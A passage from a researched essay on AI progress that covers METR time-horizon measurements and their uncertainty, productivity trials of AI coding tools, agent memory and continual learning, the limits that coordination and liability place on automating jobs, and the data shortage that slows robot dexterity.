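The wide ranges in the table come mostly from a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

The choice of curve matters too. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the same model's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

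Most of this affects the horizons more than the doubling time. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and treated the human times as uncertain. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is really half as long as METR thinks, each forecast milestone arrives only one doubling time later, or about four months at the recent rate.

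An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would distort the trend itself. METR thinks its longest human times are probably too high on average, since the longest times in any noisy set tend to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, another possible bias of this kind, and has asked METR for the data to check.

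Critics also object that METR timed the wrong people. Its professionals were skilled but new to each project, so they had to learn things that a regular employee would already know. METR agrees, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. If someone who knows the project were five times as fast (a made-up figure), a horizon of 40 hours for the newcomer would be 8 hours for the regular employee, and AI would need another 2.3 doublings to reach 40 of the employee's hours. That would take about nine months at the recent rate or 16 months at the older one.

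### Messier work and other fields

METR's horizons come almost entirely from technical work on computers. In a follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of days in software might have one of minutes in another kind of work. Horizons also vary between tests within machine learning. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, horizons in early 2026 were almost four times as long as METR's, though the doubling time was similar, at about five months. On the Remote Labor Index, long projects were no harder for agents than short ones, so a horizon may not make sense there.

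METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they come with complete instructions and a program can mark the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

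The best evidence on whether the trend carries over to real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its own coding agents do on research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these shares of tasks completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
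| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the 50% horizon in October was at most two to three hours, while METR's figure for the best models at the time was about a working week. The rates vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures like these to argue that the METR trend badly misrepresents both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He converts scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's units and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. His comparable figures from internal data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When he compares each company's data with the benchmark-based estimate for its own model, the gap is smaller,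 but the estimates are still 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

He is right that the level is far lower, but his conclusion about growth depends on the success rate used. Fitting METR's type of curve to the table above, using the midpoint of each band, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, not much slower than METR's. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because it uses only two bands, and the 80% horizons lie far outside both. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents have become much more likely to finish a long task and only slightly more dependable on short ones.

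Several things would make internal figures lower than METR's even for the same model. The estimates of human effort presumably assume someone who knows the company's code. Staff may give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR tries to remove broken ones. A run presumably doesn't count as completed without intervention if a researcher stepped in for even one minute. None of these alone seems likely to explain a ratio of 33, but together with messier work they could explain much of it.

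### Whether any horizon amounts to a job

METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Some critics doubt that any finite horizon would be enough, since an employee stays responsible for a client or a product for years.

The strength of this objection depends on how easily a job divides into parts. The imaginary bookkeeper's week consists mostly of tasks that take minutes or hours, so an AI with a one-month horizon would be little more useful there than one with a one-day horizon. The obstacles are reliability and knowledge of the firm. In a three-year construction project, decisions made in the first month constrain those in the thirtieth, so an AI's ability to keep a long piece of work on course matters much more. Even then, a long horizon removes only one of the reasons why AI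 can't do a job. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Exponential growth, or something faster?

Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the second case, the horizon can become infinite by a particular date. For example, if the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

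One reason to expect this is that each increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, but going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task means learning to plan, check and recover from mistakes. Another reason is that AI may speed up the research that improves AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of that acceleration, though METR had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing further.

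The horizon data alone don't show whether doubling times are steadily getting shorter. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date. Growth since then has clearly been faster than the old seven-month trend, but a single switch to a steeper exponential would look much the same as steadily shortening doubling times. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon grew twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra in September, whose horizon was a 40-hour week, the doubling time was about four months. This can't show a slowdown, because the range for Opus 4.6 is too wide and the two sets of tasks differ too much, but there is no sign yet that doubling times keep getting shorter.

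Nguyen and Fithian's result complicates the comparison with earlier years. After GPT-4, models passed through the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons could grow quickly without much underlying improvement. Beyond half an hour, each doubling takes more improvement, so keeping up the same doubling time means the models are improving faster than before, at least on METR's tasks.

People who expected a steep curve have been wrong about the timing at least once. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against AI 2027's faster-than-exponential line, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The line did prove too high for 2025, but by May 2026 Mythos Preview had reached about seven times GPT-5's horizon,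 on a somewhat different set of tasks.

The recent pace also depends on how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for this, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Going from 1% to 50%, for instance, is a fiftyfold increase that nobody can repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, therefore predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown so far.

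More reinforcement learning hasn't produced sudden leaps either. Greenblatt (2025) had thought it might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Choosing a research direction gives a much weaker training signal, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's horizons could therefore keep doubling on schedule while AI improves much more slowly at work with such slow feedback.

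## Why can an AI that passes professional tests still fail to replace a professional?

A model that turns complete instructions into a good spreadsheet has done one task. To replace the person who used to make the spreadsheet, it also has to do that person's other tasks, finish long pieces of work without a ruinous mistake, work with little supervision, learn how the firm operates, and satisfy whoever is liable for the result. People who expect slow automation have cited each of these requirements as an obstacle. The arithmetic behind several of their arguments is sound, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

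### The tasks that are left

If AI takes over a share s of a worker's hours and the rest of the work takes as long as before, the worker can produce at most 1/(1 − s) times as much. For example, if AI takes over 60% of a 40-hour week, the worker can do the same work in 16 hours and so produce up to 2.5 times as much in a full week. At 90%, the limit is 10 times as much. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some parts can run faster.

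The automated share still takes some human time, because someone has to give instructions and read the results. The last column below shows the case where this takes a fifth of the time the work used to take.

| Share of hours AI takes over | Highest output, if that share takes no time | Highest output, if it takes a fifth of the old time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
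| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | no limit from human time | 5 times |

The imaginary bookkeeper also fell short of the ceiling, because tracing discrepancies took two hours longer after software took over 75% of the hours. Without that extra work, output per hour would have risen to four times its earlier level, but it reached only 3.3 times.

This limit protects fewer workers than it may seem. As with the bookkeepers, if output per worker rises tenfold and customers don't buy more of the work, only one person in ten keeps a job. The share of the work left to people can also shrink. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that automating all of AI research would be worth far more than automating 90% to 99% of it, and the middle column shows why. A profession could change slowly for years and then very fast as the last few tasks are automated. The last column shows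 a different future, in which full automation adds little because a person still has to look at everything.

Dario Amodei used Amdahl's law to describe his own company, Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Some of its engineers no longer wrote any code, but he put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Under Amdahl's law, a company that removes a sixth of its work speeds up by 20%. Amodei expected the gain to keep growing as Anthropic dealt with the remaining bottlenecks.

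According to Owens (2026) in *Take the messy job*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that the messiest jobs are more likely to survive AI than the hardest ones.

### Mistakes that build up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power). At 95% per step, it completes the job less than 1% of the time.

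The calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes, but programmers routinely run tests and fix what breaks. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes the 100-step job 90% of the time. Its success therefore depends on its rate of uncorrected errors, which depends on how easily it can tell that something has gone wrong. An agent can easily notice a failed test, but it may miss a misshapen 3D model if it can't operate the viewer properly.

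*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) shows how errors can build up over a series of assignments. More than fifty industry experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments in the same role. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each one to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments but finished only 23.3% of the tasks. Compounding alone would produce similar results, since an agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it reaches would pass about 47% of all assignments and finish 25% of the tasks. But the results could also arise because the later assignments are harder.

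The test also measured how well agents could correct failed work. After a failed submission, agents could get a diagnosis based on the marking criteria and try once more. Even with this feedback, the share of assignments passed rose by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents were at least as likely to pass long projects as short ones, so compounding errors can't fully explain their failures. A long job made of steps that an agent can check may be easier for it than a short job that depends on one thing it can't see or hear.

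### The cost of checking

AI saves time only if prompting it, checking its work and redoing its failures take less time than doing the task by hand. If T is the time by hand, c the time for prompting and checking, and f the share of attempts that fail, the average time with AI is

c + f × T

Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes, prompting an AI and checking its output takes 20, and the worker redoes the whole task whenever the AI fails. If the AI fails 40% of the time, the average is 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 minutes, a saving of 16 minutes. If it fails 70% of the time, the average is 62 minutes, which is slower than working without it. The break-even failure rate is two-thirds, so an AI that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using.

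Making the check faster can help more than making the AI better. If automatic tests cut the checking time from 20 minutes to 5, the average time per task falls to 47 minutes, even with the AI that fails 70% of the time. This is one reason automation has moved faster in coding than in other professional work.

The formula assumes that the worker catches every failure. Suppose that with the better AI the worker misses a quarter of the failures, or one task in ten, and each of these takes three hours to fix later. The average then rises from 44 minutes to 56, which removes most of the saving. Asking the AI to try again can help, depending on why it failed. The average falls from 44 minutes to 38 if the second attempt has a fresh 60% chance of success, but rises to 52 if the AI always fails again on the same tasks.

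### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 to test whether these costs outweigh the benefits. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

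Experts might lose time because T in the formula is small for them. They know the project well and do the task quickly by hand, but reading and correcting somebody else's code takes them about as long as ever. However, the trial tested the tools of early 2025, and it is now mainly evidence of how badly people judge their own speed.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have changed either group's speed.

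METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

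Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others of the same length. The average saving is 22%, but if a developer withholds those two tasks, METR will measure only 5%. Measuring time was also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds a speed-up of about 6% overall, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for the tasks and developers missing from the data gives about 20%. That is modest even with assumptions chosen to lean high, although it concerns the tools of late 2025.

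Surveys give much larger figures. In a METR survey from February to April 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold speed-up. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the usual time without adding much to the project.

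Even the value figures are probably too high. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. These were different people doing different work, but the mismatch is what we would expect from the trial's results. METR's own staff, who know about those results, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

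By early 2026, AI probably sped up experienced developers by more than the trial's 6% but by much less than they said. Nobody has run a comparable trial with the models released since then, and it may no longer be possible to find enough developers willing to work without AI. Some forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on this speed-up, known as coding uplift, so the gap between the trials and the surveys matters outside software too.

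### Unwritten knowledge and learning on the job

A new employee is often not much use for the first few months, but gets better with experience. The best-known argument that AI can't do the same comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he found impressive, but he kept hiring people because people improve. His editors, for example, had noticed many small things about what his audience liked.

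Patel attributes this to the lack of an ability called continual learning. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and companies normally leave them fixed once customers start using it. During a session, the model can also use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, he found that the model's suggestions became good, but it lost what it had picked up when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

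Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would eventually have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for receipts, and even odds that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He thought that ability would have very large effects, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

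Updating a model's weights during use is one remedy, but according to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, it usually makes the model forget things it could do before, or there is too little useful data to make more than tiny changes. The essay argues that saved notes and a long context can do the same job for most practical purposes. In a reply to Patel, the newsletter Interconnects similarly called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and predicted something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

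When Patel put the argument to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei answered that a context window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. An engineer may need six months to learn a codebase that a model can just read. Patel replied that code is unusual, because most of what a programmer needs to know is in the files. Amodei thought an AI video editor could work the same way, by studying past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and asking the staff questions. He gave even odds that this would be possible within one to three years, and saw a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two.

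Agent memory has changed a good deal since Patel's first essay. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that giving agents a memory tool and clearing old material out of their context improved results on an internal search test by 39%. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act across many sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", in which the agent reorganises its notes and corrects mistakes in them. An agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, and newer models seem to be better at this. Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) mentions an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further.

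Models no longer have to forget everything overnight, but it is less clear how much agents learn from what they keep. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh every time. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews, and it scores better the fewer searches it needs. The database has cryptic column names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

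A person answering a series of questions would write a cheat sheet after the first few and need hardly any searches by the tenth. Asawa and colleagues measure learning as the improvement from experience, divided by the largest improvement possible. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window and no special memory software, scored 25.4%. The same model with a notepad scored 18.2%, and an elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons scored 8.6% with GPT-5.4 at about twice the cost. One dedicated memory system matched plain context when both used GPT-5.4, so Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that such systems do worse than plain context is a little too strong. A common failure was sticking to an early, wrong belief despite feedback.

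An AI agent can do worse with outdated notes than with none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Finding the right note is also hard. Lorica describes a system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but retrieved the right one only 40 of the 154 times it was available.

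These results mostly support Patel, though *Continual Learning Bench* tested models from the spring of 2026 or earlier. They also fit the view he had reached by the end of 2025. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish in the long term". He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. Memory tools can close much of the gap in jobs where the important knowledge is already in writing. But the builder's bookkeeper also needs some knowledge that the foreman hasn't written down, and an agent has to know that it should ask for it.

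### Coordination, trust and liability

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. Sarah O'Connor's Straits Times column *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026) calls the prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful", because it shows how little people appreciate what other people's jobs involve. The Irish Times ran the same column as *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026), with a caption saying that a surge in some kinds of output could create more coordination and decision-making.

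Pieces of work can conflict with each other, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of pieces. Four projects that share staff and customers form six pairs that could conflict, while twelve form 66. Most pairs never clash, but a firm that triples its output may still need much more than three times as much coordination.

Professionals' responsibility for their work also limits how much AI can replace them. An accountant who signs 100 tax returns a year might make a serious mistake in one of them. If AI let the accountant prepare 1,000 at the same error rate, they would be answerable for ten serious mistakes. To keep the risk the same, the error rate would have to fall tenfold, or someone would have to spend more time checking. A radiologist who signs reports on scans faces the same problem. The need for professionals in this kind of work falls only as AI becomes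 more reliable than its users would require if they weren't responsible for the mistakes, or as the law lets someone else take on the risk.

AI should make some coordination easier, however. Patel pointed out to Amodei that an AI can read all of a company's internal messages in minutes, that its copies can share what they know, and that a firm which has vetted one copy can add as many more as it likes. He argues that AI should therefore be easier to bring into a firm than a person, so slow uptake must mostly reflect what the models can't do. Amodei attributes more of the delay to the firms. At a large company, the legal, security and compliance departments have to approve a new tool, and then managers have to plan how thousands of employees will start using it. He still expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology.

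Small firms help us tell these explanations apart because they have few such procedures. Amodei says that start-ups adopt Anthropic's products many months before large companies do, which suggests that the procedures do cause some delay. But Patel's podcast has no compliance department, and he was still hiring people for the work he had tried to give to AI.

Some researchers now test all the parts of a job together by letting AI run businesses and events. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, discusses simulated vending machine businesses, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He says the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work is one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence, and calls these experiments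 the best attempts so far to measure it.

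## Why has manual work been harder to automate than desk work?

Machines took over much of the world's repetitive manual work long before AI could write a usable paragraph. A robot arm in a car factory can weld the same joint thousands of times. Cleaning hotel rooms or wiring old houses is harder to automate because the objects and their positions keep changing. Robots lag far behind at this kind of work compared with AI at desk work.

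Skill at desk work doesn't carry over to controlling a robot. When Anthropic tested language models on a robot arm in 2026, they did far better with the help of a separate model trained to produce movements than when they steered the arm directly. Even the best language models made the movement model's results slightly worse overall when they supervised it, though they helped with tasks it couldn't do alone.

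### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalls how researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

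His explanation, quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026), was that evolution has had a billion years to improve our senses and movements. We are so good at both that we don't notice how hard they are. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so it feels difficult even where it isn't. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, adds in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that people can't put physical skills into words. This is an extreme form of Polanyi's paradox. Nobody posts instructions for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, so a model's web training data doesn't include any.

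Other explanations are that physical objects are hard to handle and mistakes are hard to undo. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, points out that a grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic roughness, so an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Cloth and cables also change shape as the robot moves them. A person feels the glass begin to slip and grips harder, but artificial touch sensors are expensive, delicate and much less advanced than cameras. A coding agent can undo a change that breaks a test and try again within seconds, while a robot that breaks a glass needs someone to sweep up first. Robots are therefore slow to learn by trial and error, and risky to use.

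Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers would have to sample all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting and talk about the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox seem true. Narayanan says recognising objects in images was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. He thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots, because they could improve just as quickly.

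This is a good objection to using the paradox to predict what AI will do next. It matters less for comparing manual work with desk work, because employers pay people to clean rooms whether or not researchers find the task interesting. The vision example also fits Physical Intelligence's explanation of the paradox, that machines do badly at skills they have little data on. If that is right, robots could improve quickly once somebody collects enough data.

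### How a robot learns a task now

A scripted factory robot repeats movements that a programmer specified. A person controls a teleoperated robot remotely, so a video of one shows what the hardware can do but not whether the robot's own software could have produced the same movements. An autonomous robot's software uses sensor data to determine its movements.

Most recent progress in handling objects comes from autonomous robots that learn from demonstrations. To teach a robot to fold a towel, engineers usually do the following:

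1. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times. Each recording combines camera images with the positions of the robot's motors.
2. A model receives the images and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and predicts the next second or two of movement. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what the person did.
3. The robot then uses the model in a loop. It takes new images, predicts a short stretch of movement, carries it out and looks again.

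A robot foundation model learns from broad data before engineers train it on a specific task, such as handling a towel. It usually begins as a model trained on text and images, so it starts with some information about towels, and then learns from recordings of many other robot tasks. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the task they care about.

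To test how much the broad training helps, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on a set of household tasks, with under nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. When it fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, the robots never completed a task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a larger comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. A fine-tuned general model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks.

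### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots need video matched with motor commands, which is much scarcer than the data used to train chatbots. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year's worth. Companies had collected it in under a year, and at that rate, collecting as much robot data as the model's would take about 100,000 years.

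He doesn't expect to wait that long. He thinks general-purpose robots will arrive eventually, and uses the figure to argue that remote control alone won't produce enough data soon. The start-up Generalist has since collected far more. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reported 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, with 10,000 more added each week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Generalist gathers such data with wearable pincers that record people's movements as they work, so it doesn't need a robot for every hour of data.

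| Data | Years, if played without a break |
| --- | --- |
| Text and images behind a vision-language model | 100,000 |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 |
| Largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of, August 2025 | 1 |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting robots, over four years | 22 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 57 |

At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist gathers about 59 years of data per year and would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If it doubled its collection every year, it would need about eleven years. The 1,700-year estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption that collection never speeds up.

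Nobody knows whether 100,000 years of data is the right target. Robot models usually start from vision-language models, so they already benefit from the text and images used to train those models. But an hour of folding the same towel probably teaches a robot less than an hour of varied work, so counting years of data can overstate progress.

Roboticists disagree about how much data alone can improve robots. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate, moderated by Goldberg, in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data-driven methods. Goldberg would combine these methods with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make robots reliable enough to sell, and those robots would then collect data while they work.

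### Human video, simulation and working robots

The most plentiful alternative to robot data is video of people. Goldberg doubts that ordinary internet video will be much use soon, because recovering exact finger movements from a flat image is so hard. Researchers have had more success with video from head-mounted cameras and software that tracks the wearer's hands.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of such video, then taught it five tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps, with 20 to 100 robot demonstrations each. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. In a separate test, they added a training stage with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings from matching scenes. The robot then folded shirts with an 88% success rate after one robot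 demonstration and 100 human ones. Without either the large video collection or the matching recordings, it failed.

A more controlled study, *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), had weaker results. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real robot, errors in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. In simulated kitchens, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either rise could be due to chance.

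These studies may not conflict. *EgoStudy* had less than a tenth as much video in total as Zheng and colleagues used. It also used fingertip positions to represent finger movements, while Zheng and colleagues converted human hand movements into joint angles for the robot's hand, which worked more consistently when they tried both. In both studies, the models also learned from robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that human data helps more when a model has already trained on more varied robot data, so human video seems to add to the value of robot data without replacing it.

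Simulation can produce any amount of data, and Goldberg agrees that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. He considers it unreliable for handling objects, because small errors in friction and contact produce movements that look right but fail in reality. Using more varied scenes helps with at least part of the problem. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), researchers trained robots to stack cups in simulated scenes. Adding demonstrations in the same scenes helped at first, but the gains levelled off, while spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more scenes kept improving results in new scenes. However, stacking cups involves little of the bending that makes cloth and cables hard to simulate.

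Working robots provide the most realistic data, but only about the work they already do. Ambi's 22 years of data come from sorting over 100 million parcels, at about seven seconds each. Goldberg says the data helped the company move on to stacking parcels, which is quite a different skill. In 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that including data from its partner Weave's laundry-folding robots in pretraining cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. This shows that data from working robots can improve the same kind of work, but not how much folding laundry would help a robot clean a bathroom.

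### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks videos of people are the wrong data for teaching robots dexterity, no matter how many of them companies collect. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already knew how to record the signal and keep the parts that people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out how much they could compress speech before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

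Human hands depend heavily on that missing information. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of each hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Video of her hands would record how they moved but not what she felt. Brooks also thinks most projects learn the wrong thing, because they map what the robot senses directly to its next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

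Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots, which had simple pincers and no force sensors, used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. The roboticist Benjie Holson had set these challenges partly because he expected them to require force feedback or many-fingered hands. He later wrote that he was "wrong on all those counts", according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

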